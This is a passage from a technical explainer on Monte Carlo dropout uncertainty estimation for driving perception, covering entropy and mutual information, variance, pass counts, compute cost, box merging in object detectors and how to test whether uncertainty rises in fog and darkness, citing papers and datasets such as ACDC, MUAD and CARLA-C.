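−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

Thick fog could produce four passes at 0.5. If the figure is almost the same grey as the background, the image may contain too little evidence for any masked version of the network to give one answer a higher probability than the other. Predictive entropy is at its maximum, so a system that relied on it would flag the figure as uncertain. Mutual information and variance are both zero, so a system that relied on either would treat the foggy figure as no more uncertain than a perfectly clear one. The variation ratio is unreliable here because a slight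 shift to 0.51 on every pass would bring it to zero.

The split between 0.95 and 0.05 could come from a raindrop on the windscreen that bends a person's outline into a shape the network never met in training. Some masks keep features that still match a person, and others remove them. Predictive entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the fog, but mutual information separates the two cases, at 0.71 bits here. The car should be cautious in both, so the distinction is mainly useful to the engineer. Images with high mutual information are good candidates for the next training set, whereas more training may do little to help the network detect a figure completely hidden by fog.

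In the last row, low sun might turn a post into a dark silhouette that every pass classifies as a person, so the car brakes unnecessarily. The reverse error is worse. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night might get a probability of 0.05 on every pass. The mean changes to 0.05, but every uncertainty score stays the same, because the scores do not depend on which of the two classes is more likely. No other formula could detect either error from these four numbers, since a clear and correctly recognised image could produce the same ones.

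### Distances and other continuous outputs

Entropy does not suit outputs such as the distance to a car or the position of a box edge. The variance between passes is the natural measure of disagreement, but it leaves out the noise in the measurement itself. In Gal and Ghahramani's method, that noise is one fixed number for all images. Kendall and Gal let it depend on the image. Their network has two outputs on each pass, an estimate ŷ_t and a predicted noise variance σ̂²_t, and the total variance is

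Var(y) ≈ [(1/T) × Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) × Σ ŷ_t)²] + (1/T) × Σ σ̂²_t

The part in square brackets is the spread between passes, or epistemic uncertainty. The last part is the average predicted noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four passes put a car in fog at 38, 44, 40 and 46 m, with noise variances of 14, 18, 15 and 17 m². The mean distance is 42 m, the spread between passes is 10 m² and the average noise is 16 m². The total is 26 m², which gives a standard deviation of 5.1 m, compared with 3.2 m from the spread between passes alone.

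Nobody has to label the training images with their noise levels. The network learns them from the loss for each training example:

loss = ½ × exp(−s) × (y − ŷ)² + ½ × s, where s = log σ̂²

A larger s shrinks the penalty for an error but also adds to the loss directly. For an error of 2 m, the loss is lowest when σ̂² is 4 m², the square of the error. So the network learns to predict a high variance for the kinds of input on which it tends to make large errors. Predicting the logarithm keeps the variance positive, which avoids division by zero.

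For classification, Kendall and Gal add random noise of a predicted size to the raw scores before softmax. They draw many noise samples, but only the softmax step has to run again, so this adds little computation. On CamVid, mIoU rose from 67.1 to 67.4 with predicted noise, to 67.2 with dropout passes and to 67.5 with both. These gains are too small to justify the passes for accuracy alone.

Predicting the noise requires retraining the network with the new loss. Segú, Loquercio and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, avoid this by treating the camera's noise as known. On each dropout pass, their method carries a mean and a variance for every pixel through the layers, then adds the resulting output variance to the spread between passes. On a network that predicts steering angles from road images, adding the camera noise raised the log-likelihood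 from 0.776 with dropout passes alone to 1.039, close to the 1.110 of Kendall and Gal's approach. The typical steering error was 0.088 with dropout passes alone, 0.099 with their method and 0.114 with Kendall and Gal's.

The comparison suggests that the spread between passes understates the real error, but the remedy suits darkness better than fog. Segú and colleagues model the noise as independent random errors in each pixel, which describes a sensor in the dark reasonably well, provided the assumed noise level rises as the light falls. Fog instead adds a smooth grey glow, which the noise figure in a camera's data sheet does not cover.

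### How many passes are enough

Averaging over T random passes leaves a sampling error of

standard error of the mean = s / √T

where s now stands for the standard deviation between passes. If s is 0.2, the error in the mean probability is about 0.09 with 5 passes, 0.045 with 20 and 0.028 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many passes.

Vision papers commonly use 5 to 50 passes. Kendall and Gal used 50. Small networks allow far more, and Segú and colleagues used 1,000.

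The spread takes more passes to settle than the mean. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by 35 per cent with 5 passes, 16 per cent with 20 and 10 per cent with 50. A small test in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) supports this. It treated 10,000 passes as the truth and compared shorter runs with a formula that needs no sampling. On a dataset of Boston house prices, just over 100 passes were enough to estimate the mean better than the formula did, but even 500 passes estimated the standard deviation less accurately than the formula.

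Too few passes also bias mutual information downwards. With a single pass it is always zero. In the raindrop example, each pass is equally likely to return 0.95 or 0.05. Two passes agree half the time, which gives a mutual information of zero, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.71. The average is 0.36, half the true value. The shortfall is roughly 1/T of the true value, or 20 per cent with 5 passes and 5 per cent with 20. An experiment should therefore use the same T for every weather condition. Using 50 passes on clear images and 10 on foggy ones would lower the fog score by about 8 per cent relative to the clear score, even if the true disagreement were equal.

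The right number of passes, T, also depends on how the score will be used. In a test that averages over a thousand foggy images, most of the random error cancels out, so 10 passes may be enough. An alarm that has to act on one frame may need more, because its error isn't averaged out across images. A practical way to choose T is to run 100 passes on a few hundred validation images, compute the scores from the first 5, 10, 20 and 50 passes, and keep the smallest number that ranks the images in nearly the same order as all 100.

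### What the passes cost

If each pass takes 15 ms, running 20 in sequence takes 300 ms. A car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 m before the score is ready, compared with 0.4 m during a single pass.

Large segmentation networks can be much slower. Kendall and Gal's DenseNet took 150 ms to process one 640 × 480-pixel image on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics processor (GPU), and they report that 50 passes often made it 50 times slower. At 7.5 seconds per image, a vehicle moving at the same speed would travel 208 m before the result was ready. Predicting the noise added almost nothing to the running time, so they recommend that method for real-time use. They left estimating epistemic uncertainty quickly as an open problem.

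### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest saving is to place dropout only in the last layers. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the program can compute it once and store it:

total time = time before the first dropout layer + T × time after it

If 13 of the 15 ms come before that layer, 20 passes take 53 ms instead of 300, and the car travels 1.5 m. Postels and colleagues used this kind of caching in their tests of Bayesian SegNet. Running time still rose in proportion to the number of passes, but more slowly when dropout came later. Placing dropout late always leaves uncertainty about the early layers out of the score.

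Batching can speed up the passes without making the estimate worse. The program puts T copies of the image into one batch, each copy gets its own random mask, and the GPU processes them in parallel. If the GPU has enough spare capacity, T passes take little longer than one. The total computation stays the same, however, and memory use grows with T. Kendall and Gal found it difficult to run DenseNet this way because of its memory use. Batching works best with caching, because then only the stored features and the last few layers need copies.

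Postels and colleagues describe an earlier method that saves computation on video by running only one pass per frame and treating neighbouring frames as repeated views of the same scene. However, at 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves almost a metre between frames and about 18 m over 20 frames, so some of the disagreement between passes would come from real changes in the scene.

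Analytic variance propagation removes the sampling altogether. Postels and colleagues treat dropout as an error of known size and calculate how it spreads through the rest of the network, much as a physicist carries measurement errors through a formula. There are three steps:

1. At a dropout layer, a unit with value a acquires a variance of p(1 − p)a², or pa² / (1 − p) if the layer rescales the surviving units.
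2. At a layer of weights, each output's variance is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight.
3. At a nonlinear step such as softmax, the slope of the function at that point determines how much the variance grows or shrinks.

Step 2 is exact only if the inputs vary independently. Two inputs with a variance of 1 and weights of 1 give an output variance of 2 if they are independent, but 4 if they always move together. Tracking every pair in a layer of N units would require a table with N² entries, or 10 billion for a feature map of 100,000 values. For images, Postels and colleagues therefore treat the units as independent, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of an ordinary forward pass.

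That simplification causes the most error when dropout is far from the output. With dropout in the middle layers of Bayesian SegNet, the calculated variance was much too low, and the average gap was 93.7 per cent of the average sampled variance. Sorting pixels by the calculated variance still separated right from wrong labels about as well as sorting them by the variance from 50 passes. The shortcut can therefore identify the most uncertain parts of an image, but it needs its own threshold.

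Postels and colleagues also checked whether the calculated variance responds to unfamiliar objects. They trained a version with a single dropout layer near the output on street scenes, leaving out the pedestrian and cyclist classes. Compared with a network trained on all classes, the variance rose most for those two. This is encouraging for new kinds of object, but they did not test bad weather here. The method returns variances rather than sets of probabilities, so it does not provide mutual information directly.

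Distillation moves the repeated passes from driving to training. A slow "teacher" network runs many dropout passes on each training image, and a "student" learns to reproduce the mean and the uncertainty score in one pass. The student's score is only a learned estimate of the teacher's. If the training images all show clear days, few of the teacher's scores will be high, and the student may not learn to give high scores in fog. Adding foggy and dark images to the training set should help, and they need no human labels because the teacher supplies the targets. *Distilling Object Detectors via Monte Carlo Dropout* instead uses the passes to measure how reliable the teacher's knowledge is, in order to train a better detector.

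Detectors in a moving car have the tightest time limits. *Leveraging Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Quantification in Real-Time Object Detection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to autonomous vehicles and gives extreme weather and unusual lighting as reasons for needing it. At 30 frames per second, a detector has 33 ms to process each frame. If a full pass takes 15 ms, there is time for only two, and fitting in 20 would require each to take less than 1.7 ms. A real-time version therefore has to either compute a noisy score from very few passes or share most of the computation between passes.

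*A Fast Uncertainty Estimation Method for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Wang, Zhao and Cheng, 2024) replaces the repeated passes with several output heads on one detector. The image goes through the network once, and the differences between the heads' outputs replace the differences between passes. The number of heads limits the number of samples, and any layers the heads share add nothing to the spread, just as the earlier layers add nothing when dropout is applied only in the last layers.

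## Combining repeated passes in an object detector

The outputs of a classifier or a segmentation network are easy to average over repeated passes, because each number means the same thing in every pass. A detector's list of boxes, however, changes from pass to pass. The third box may be a parked car in one list and a cyclist in the next, and some lists are shorter because the detector missed an object. The program therefore has to match boxes across passes before it can average them.

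### Matching the boxes

Within a single pass, most detectors, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, propose many overlapping boxes for each object, then use non-maximum suppression to keep the highest-scoring box and delete those that overlap it heavily. Merging across passes combines the remaining boxes from each pass instead of deleting them, because the differences between them are used to estimate uncertainty.

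Müller and colleagues merged boxes with the Basic Sequential Algorithmic Scheme (BSAS), which takes all the boxes from all the passes one at a time:

1. Start a cluster with the first box.
2. Compare the next box with every existing cluster that has the same winning class, using intersection over union (IoU) to measure the overlap.
3. If the largest overlap reaches a threshold, add the box to that cluster. If not, start a new cluster.
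4. When no boxes are left, average the coordinates and the class probabilities within each cluster.

Each cluster becomes an "observation" with one box and one set of probabilities, so the entropy formulas work as they do for a classifier. Step 4 needs the probabilities of all classes, which standard detection code discards. Müller and colleagues had to rewrite the post-processing in both software libraries they used.

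The class condition in step 2 keeps a cyclist separate from the bicycle underneath, but it can also hide disagreement between passes. Suppose four passes draw the same box around a figure. Two give "pedestrian" 0.95 and "cyclist" 0.05, and two give the reverse. Merging all four gives a predictive entropy of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.71 bits. With the class condition, they form two observations, each with an entropy of 0.29 bits and a mutual information of zero. The disagreement then shows up only as two overlapping boxes with different labels, which a later step has to look for.

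### The first test on a detector

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, were the first to apply the method to object detection. In open-set conditions, some objects are of kinds that were not in the detector's training data, and the detector tends to give them a familiar label. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned SSD, a one-step detector, on COCO and tested it on 30,000 computer-generated images of rooms. The images contained 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector.

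They grouped boxes that overlapped by at least 0.95, regardless of class. A threshold of 0.8 often merged boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes. They then rejected every observation whose entropy exceeded a limit, which they varied from 0.1 to 2.5. An open-set error is an observation that passes this test but gives an unknown object a known label. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

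| Detector | Best F1 | Recall | Precision | Open-set errors at best F1 | Open-set errors at F1 of 0.220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, one pass | 0.220 | 0.165 | 0.328 | 18,331 | 18,331 |
| SSD, one pass, entropy test | 0.227 | 0.160 | 0.392 | 12,638 | Not given |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.364 | 20,991 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 0.292 | 0.244 | 0.364 | 24,922 | 8,313 |
| Dropout, 42 passes | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.347 | 32,034 | 9,256 |

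At its best F1, the 42-pass detector made 75 per cent more open-set errors than ordinary SSD. With a stricter entropy threshold that lowered its F1 to SSD's, it made about half as many. Repeated passes find more objects, both known and unknown, and the threshold determines how many uncertain detections are kept.

The halving overstates dropout's contribution, because SSD with the entropy test and no dropout had already cut the errors to 12,638 at a slightly higher F1. Compared with that baseline, 10 passes removed about a third of the errors. The errors are also counted per observation rather than per object, and the strict overlap rule often splits one object into several observations. In one example image, a single pass gave 9 boxes, while 42 passes gave 393 boxes that merged into 29 observations.

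### Comparing ways to merge

Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, tested whether the merging rule matters. They trained SSD on Pascal VOC, put dropout with a rate of 0.5 in two late layers and ran 20 passes. They compared BSAS with three other methods:

- A stricter BSAS never puts two boxes from the same pass in one cluster.
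- The Hungarian method pairs each pass's boxes with the existing clusters at the lowest total cost.
- HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of box positions.

Their main measure was the uncertainty error:

uncertainty error = ½ × (share of correct detections rejected) + ½ × (share of wrong detections accepted)

They used the entropy threshold that minimised this. Zero is perfect, and a useless score gets 50 per cent. The table gives the best version of each method. The first three error columns pair the correct detections on 4,952 Pascal VOC images with, respectively, mistakes on those same images, false detections in 918 COCO images with no known classes, and false detections in 2,899 underwater images.

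| Method | Known classes | Unknown everyday objects | Underwater | All | mAP, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no dropout | 22.7 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 21.6 | 53.0 |
| BSAS, overlap 0.95 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 56.6 |
| BSAS, overlap 0.95, same class | 21.6 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 17.5 | 56.6 |
| Stricter BSAS, overlap 0.9, same class | 20.7 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 58.0 |
| Hungarian, same class | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.8 | 18.3 | 56.7 |
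| HDBSCAN | 21.3 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 19.8 | 56.2 |

BSAS with an overlap of 0.95 and the same class had the lowest error overall, and Müller and colleagues cite this comparison for their own merging step. But none of these tests varied the weather. Fog and darkness mostly obscure familiar objects such as cars and people, so the results for known classes are probably the most relevant. For those classes, the improvement over a single pass was only about one point, and the two methods that allow one box per pass did better. Miller and colleagues explain that plain BSAS sometimes merges two boxes from the same pass, which raises the uncertainty of correct detections.

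*GroupEnsemble*, which obtains several sets of boxes from one transformer detector, had the same problem. Some clusters held more boxes than there were sets, either because one set contained two boxes for the same object or because two objects stood close together. It solved this by allowing each cluster at most one box from each set.

The merging step can fail in crowded scenes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) used DBSCAN, a relative of HDBSCAN, to group three-dimensional boxes from six dropout passes. Both accuracy and uncertainty estimates were worse than with single-pass methods, and doubling the number of passes did not help.

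### A pedestrian in fog

Suppose a detector runs five passes over a foggy street and finds a pedestrian in three of them, with scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48. In those passes, the left edge of the box is at pixels 100, 104 and 96, and the right edge stays at pixel 150.

The first question is whether the three boxes merge at all. The closest pair has an IoU of about 0.93, so with a threshold of 0.95 they form three separate clusters. Miller and colleagues kept only clusters of two or more boxes in the 2018 comparison, so under their best rule this pedestrian would disappear. In general, a box of width w that moves sideways by d pixels overlaps its old position by

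IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

which stays above 0.95 only if d is less than w/39. A nearby car 390 pixels wide can move by 10 pixels, but a distant pedestrian 39 pixels wide can move by only one. The rule is therefore hardest on small, distant objects, which are also the ones that fog hides first. Anyone using it on driving images should try lower thresholds too.

With a threshold of 0.8, the three boxes merge. Their mean score is 0.55, but if the two misses count as zero, the mean over all five passes is 0.33. Counting a miss as zero is too harsh, because a miss only means the score was below the detector's cut-off. If the cut-off was 0.3, the true mean lies between 0.33 and 0.45.

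The choice matters even more for the uncertainty. If each score is treated as the probability that a pedestrian is there, the mutual information over the three passes that found the figure is only 0.01 bits, because their scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 are similar. Counting the misses as zero raises it to about 0.3 bits. Most of the disagreement is about whether anything is there, and averaging only the successful passes leaves that out. The program should at least record that three of the five passes found the object. A low count often indicates a false alarm, as *GroupEnsemble* points out, but in fog it may also indicate a real person who is barely visible.

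Raising the cut-off to 0.5 removes the box with the score of 0.48 and leaves two observations of the pedestrian, with a mean score of 0.585. The standard deviation of the left edge falls from 4 pixels to 2.8. The pedestrian looks more probable and better located, even though the evidence is weaker.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2021), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection*, keep the most confident box in each group instead of averaging. Here, that would be the box with a score of 0.62. In tests on synthetic video with two detectors and three dropout passes, this gave better detections than averaging. This method suits an ensemble in which each detector is good at different objects, but it discards the disagreement that Monte Carlo dropout is supposed to measure.

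### Uncertainty about the box's position

A car also needs a measure of how reliable the edges of a box are. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) pointed out that the leading detectors reported a score for the label but nothing comparable for the position. With repeated passes, the variance of the box coordinates within a cluster provides that measure. In the fog example, the left edges at 100, 104 and 96 have a sample variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 pixels.

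In their 2018 comparison, Miller and colleagues checked this variance against the true boxes. With BSAS, observations that overlapped a real object by 0.7 or more had clearly less spread than those that overlapped by 0.3 or less. Some badly placed boxes still had a low variance because the passes agreed on the wrong position. The BSAS threshold also limits how large the variance can get. At 0.95, a box 39 pixels wide cannot have much more than a pixel of sideways spread, even in thick fog, because boxes further away go into other clusters. The Hungarian method and HDBSCAN have no such limit, so a single mismatched box can give a well-placed observation a large variance.

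As with distances, the spread between passes does not include noise in the image itself. Gaussian YOLO estimates that noise by predicting a mean and a variance for each of the four box coordinates. Deepshikha and colleagues combined it with Monte Carlo DropBlock, and YOLOv4's accuracy (mAP50) rose from 0.648 to 0.671. They did not test whether the predicted variances matched the real errors.

Lyu and colleagues got better results by setting the uncertainty of each corner to a fixed percentage of the box's width and height than by measuring the spread across passes. The best percentage was 30. Three passes give a very noisy estimate of spread, which may be why a much cruder rule that ignores the image worked better. They scored the results with probability-based detection quality, which combines the probability of the correct class with the accuracy of the box and penalises both false detections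 and missed objects.

Other methods need less sampling or none. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of an already trained detector. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) builds on this approach to estimate the uncertainty of all boxes in a limited number of passes. It describes Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks as unsuitable for such a detector because they require training several models and rely on sampling. The first objection applies more to ensembles, since dropout needs only one trained model.

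### Detectors that score each class separately

Faster R-CNN uses softmax, so its class probabilities add up to one. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR instead ask a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and the answers can add up to anything. Müller and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of each answer and average over all the classes:

U = (1/C) × Σ_c [−P̄(c) × log₂ P̄(c) − (1 − P̄(c)) × log₂ (1 − P̄(c))]

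If "pedestrian" has a mean probability of 0.5 and every other class is at zero, the detection has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin flip. Averaged over COCO's 80 classes, that becomes 1/80, or 0.0125 bits, which a reader used to softmax entropies would take for near certainty. Dividing by 80 does not change the order of the detections, but a threshold chosen for Faster R-CNN would never flag any of them.

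The order can still be wrong, because the other 79 classes rarely have probabilities of exactly zero. If each has a probability of 0.01, together they add about 0.08 bits to the average. A pedestrian with a probability of 0.99 then scores 0.081 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.092. A small change in the other classes' probabilities can outweigh that difference. On ordinary COCO photographs, the average was 0.009 bits for YOLOv8x and 0.094 for RT-DETRx with unit dropout. This tenfold gap may reflect these leftover probabilities more than the detectors' reliability. Using the entropy of the winning class alone avoids the problem but ignores confusion between classes.

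### Objects that no pass finds

If every pass misses a pedestrian, there is no box to merge and so no uncertainty score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that missed detections have no confidence attached and need to be treated separately. In driving, this means that a detector never estimates the probability that an area without boxes is free of obstacles, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out. This matters most in fog and darkness, where misses are common. In Mahin and colleagues' night tests, the smallest YOLO detector missed 91 per cent of buses, and none of those buses had a score.

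More passes recover some of these objects. If each pass has a 10 per cent chance of finding the pedestrian, the chance that all T passes miss is 0.9ᵀ, which is 59 per cent for 5 passes and 12 per cent for 20. Requiring at least two boxes per observation raises the chance of a miss over 20 passes to 39 per cent. Miller and colleagues found in 2017 that recall rose with the number of passes, and that requiring more boxes per observation lowered the best F1 score. But more passes will not help if the pedestrian's features are too faint to detect under any dropout mask.

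Lowering the confidence cut-off keeps more low-confidence detections, but it also lets in many false boxes and makes errors more likely when boxes are merged. Müller and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.7 and found that the cut-off affected the balance between accuracy and error ranking more than any other setting, whereas the number of passes had little effect. Lyu and colleagues could use very low cut-offs only by running non-maximum suppression a second time to remove the extra boxes.

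Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, replace the cut-off with a second, smaller classifier that uses several uncertainty measures to decide which boxes are real. This improved mAP, but dropout was not the best source of those measures. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a driving dataset, a correct box ranked above a wrong one 93.4 per cent of the time with dropout, 97.9 per cent with the detector's ordinary score and 99.2 per cent with their own method, which measures how strongly a prediction would change the weights if the network trained on it. The second classifier needs labelled examples, and if they all come from clear days, it may learn that faint boxes are false and discard the pedestrians that the lower cut-off had kept.

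**Maps of the whole image.** A segmentation network gives every pixel a score, including those outside any box. Running one beside the detector requires a second set of passes, and it can still label a dark figure as road with high confidence. Using the detector's raw output instead takes less computation. YOLO scores candidate boxes at fixed places across the image, so the program can average the scores at each place before non-maximum suppression, without matching boxes between passes. However, a hidden pedestrian with a raw score of 0.02 on every pass is indistinguishable from empty road.

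*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* instead models where objects are likely to be across the whole image. In the simplest model of this kind, if the predicted average number of objects in the car's path is 0.1, the probability that the path is empty is exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. A route planner needs this probability, but getting it requires a new training loss, and a model trained on clear days would still be extrapolating in fog.

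**Scores for the whole image.** Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, predict how accurate a detector will be on each image. A low predicted accuracy can indicate a bad frame even if some objects in it have no box. It does not show where the missed objects are, so the car can only respond in a general way, such as by slowing down. The paper also proposes a calibration error that starts from the real objects instead of the predicted boxes, so that missed objects count against the detector. This error can only be computed when the real objects' locations are known, so it is useful for testing detectors but not while driving.

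## Designing a test of whether uncertainty rises in bad conditions

A claim that an uncertainty score "works in fog" can mean that average uncertainty is higher in fog than in clear air, that wrong predictions on foggy images have higher uncertainty scores than right ones, or that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are still right 80 per cent of the time in fog. A network can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so each needs its own measure.

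### Average uncertainty and severity

When the test images come in graded steps, such as five levels of rain, Spearman's rank correlation measures whether uncertainty rises with severity. Rank the levels by severity and again by mean uncertainty, and let d be the difference between a level's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of levels. Suppose the mean entropy from clear weather to the heaviest rain is 0.20, 0.24, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.40 bits. The second and third levels are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, compared with 1 if entropy had risen at every step.

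The correlation doesn't measure the size of the rise. Entropy that rose steadily from 0.200 to 0.204 across five levels would also give a ρ of 1, although the difference is too small for any alarm to use. The correlation also needs enough levels. With three, a meaningless score has a one in six chance of rising at every step, compared with one in 120 for five. If the data contain only a clear and a bad version of each scene, the share of pairs in which uncertainty rises is a simpler measure.

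Uncertainty should rise only if recognition gets worse. Mahin and colleagues tested detectors that lost at most 3 per cent of their mAP50 in fog, so a flat uncertainty score there would not have been a fault. Müller and colleagues account for this by plotting accuracy and entropy side by side for each kind of shift.

### Separating wrong predictions from right ones

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Suppose two wrong predictions have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

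The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), used earlier to compare dropout settings, depends on the same ordering. Accuracy on these five predictions starts at 0.60, then becomes 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 as predictions are discarded one at a time, most uncertain first. The average is 0.80. It would have been 0.87 if both mistakes had been discarded first.

AUARC is hard to compare between conditions because it depends on how accurate the network was to begin with. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time gets about 0.90 even if its uncertainty scores are random, which beats the perfect ordering in the example. AUARC will therefore usually fall in fog even if the ranking is as good as before. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, correct for this with a relative score. When random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged,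 it comes to

relative score = (area − overall accuracy) / (best possible area − overall accuracy)

Random scores now get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The five predictions get (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75.

Pooling the conditions can make a ranking look better than it is. Suppose 100 clear-weather predictions all have an uncertainty of 0.2 and 10 of them are wrong, while 100 predictions in fog all have an uncertainty of 0.6 and 50 are wrong. Within each condition, the score can't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.74, only because the fog predictions have higher scores and are wrong more often. Postels and colleagues compute their measures both ways, pooled for the main comparison and separately for each severity. Someone driving through fog needs the separate figure because every prediction is made in fog.

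Researchers in this field also use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, as Franchi and colleagues do in MUAD. The two uses can rank methods differently. In tests by Postels and colleagues, some single-pass methods detected unfamiliar images better than dropout or ensembles did, but were worse at identifying their own mistakes.

### Confidence and accuracy

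To compute ECE, weight the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence group, or bin, by the bin's size:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Take 100 detections. In one bin, 60 have a confidence of 0.9 and 54 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.9. In another, 40 have a confidence of 0.8 but only 20 are right, an accuracy of 0.5. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.12

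Overall, 74 of the 100 detections are right. Replacing every confidence with 0.74 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the AUROC would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 because confidence would no longer separate right detections from wrong ones. Mukhoti and Gal similarly object that temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax, can make an ordinary network and a Bayesian one equally well calibrated, so ECE may not show which one's predictions are guesses. ECE also requires a probability, so it cannot assess mutual information or variance directly.

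The meaning of "calibration" also needs checking, because Postels and colleagues use it for the ability to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, which they measure with AUROC and their relative score. A network can be well calibrated in this sense and still have a large ECE.

Mukhoti and Gal propose two measures that are closer to how a vehicle would use the score: the probability that a prediction is accurate if the network is certain, and the probability that the network is uncertain if the prediction is wrong. They slide a small window over a segmented image and use two thresholds to label each patch as accurate or inaccurate and as certain or uncertain. One option they give for the uncertainty threshold is the average uncertainty over a validation set. In a weather test, that set should contain clear images and the threshold should stay fixed, because a new threshold for fog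 would hide any failure of the old one. The share of patches flagged as uncertain also matters, because a network that flags every patch would catch all its mistakes.

### The test images

No dataset combines real weather, graded severity and exactly matched scenes. The table compares six common choices. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built one of them, the weather split of COCO-O, by searching the web for photographs of COCO's 80 classes in rain, snow and fog.

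| Dataset | Size | Severity | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 real images: 1,006 at night, 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow | One strong level | Place, through clear views of the same scenes |
| MUAD | 10,413 rendered images, 6,501 of them for testing | None, medium and high | Weather in training and amount of fog, rain or snow |
| CARLA-C | 128 simulated sequences of 500 frames for training and validation, plus test data | 36 sun angles, four steps of rain | Time of day and amount of rain |
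| Foggy Cityscapes | Foggy copies of Cityscapes images | Set by the fog formula | Everything except the fog |
| BDD100K | 10,000 real images with pixel labels, plus a detection set | Ungraded | Little, as it has no matched views |
| COCO-O weather | 961 real images, 4,509 objects | Ungraded | Little, as the scenes all differ |

For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove the same routes in bad and clear conditions and used GPS to pair the frames. They kept the conditions apart, so the fog images, for example, come from daytime without rain or snow. But the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow and in front of it on the clear drives, so those pairs differ by the glass as well as the weather. The night pairs don't have this problem. The 4,006 labels all belong to the bad-condition images, so you can use the pairs to test whether uncertainty rises but not to measure how much accuracy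 falls. Sakaridis and colleagues also withhold the labels of the 2,000 test images for their benchmark, which leaves 2,006 labelled images for computing an AUROC.

MUAD's training images include no bad weather, but about a third of the images in every set show night, so bad weather is new to a network trained only on those images and darkness is not. Franchi and colleagues based raindrop speed and size on observations of real rain, but they chose the two severity levels by eye because they knew of no standard way to measure bad weather for driving. Each test set also mixes fog, rain and snow, so a rise in uncertainty from one set to the next does not show which of them caused it.

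Postels and colleagues made CARLA-C with the driving simulator CARLA. They trained on midday scenes, with the sun at 90°, and lowered the sun in 5° steps to 15°, then in 1° steps until it was 5° below the horizon, since light changes fastest in that range. A rank correlation over these 36 levels is much more informative than one over MUAD's three levels.

Foggy Cityscapes has the most closely matched image pairs. The clear and foggy versions of each image show the same cars in the same places, so the same labels fit both.

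BDD100K is better suited to detection than to segmentation. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, 40 per cent of its detection images were taken at night, but only 345 of its 10,000 segmentation images were, and only 23 of those 10,000 show fog. They also found severe errors in its pixel labels for bad conditions. COCO-O's weather split includes some rainy nights but has no separate category for darkness.

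### What synthetic weather leaves out

Adding fog to a clear photograph leaves out other changes that bad weather can bring, such as lit headlights, open umbrellas and drops on the lens. Mao and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding synthetic images: changes in an object's pose or shape are hard to synthesise, and the process introduces artefacts that real photographs lack. An artefact could raise uncertainty by itself, in which case the test would measure the network's response to the editing rather than to the weather.

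A full simulator such as CARLA can render wet roads and moving rain, but the whole image is artificial. Franchi and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the synthetic dataset MUAD and tested it on real Cityscapes images, where it scored 16.7 mIoU, compared with 76.8 for a network trained on Cityscapes. Matching the colours of the two datasets raised the score to 32.1, still less than half that of the Cityscapes-trained network. They defend synthetic data by arguing that real datasets give no control over the amount of noise, and that methods rank in a similar order on MUAD and on real images. I would use synthetic images to find out how uncertainty changes as the weather gets worse, and real ones to check that the result holds outside the simulator.

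### Controls and baselines

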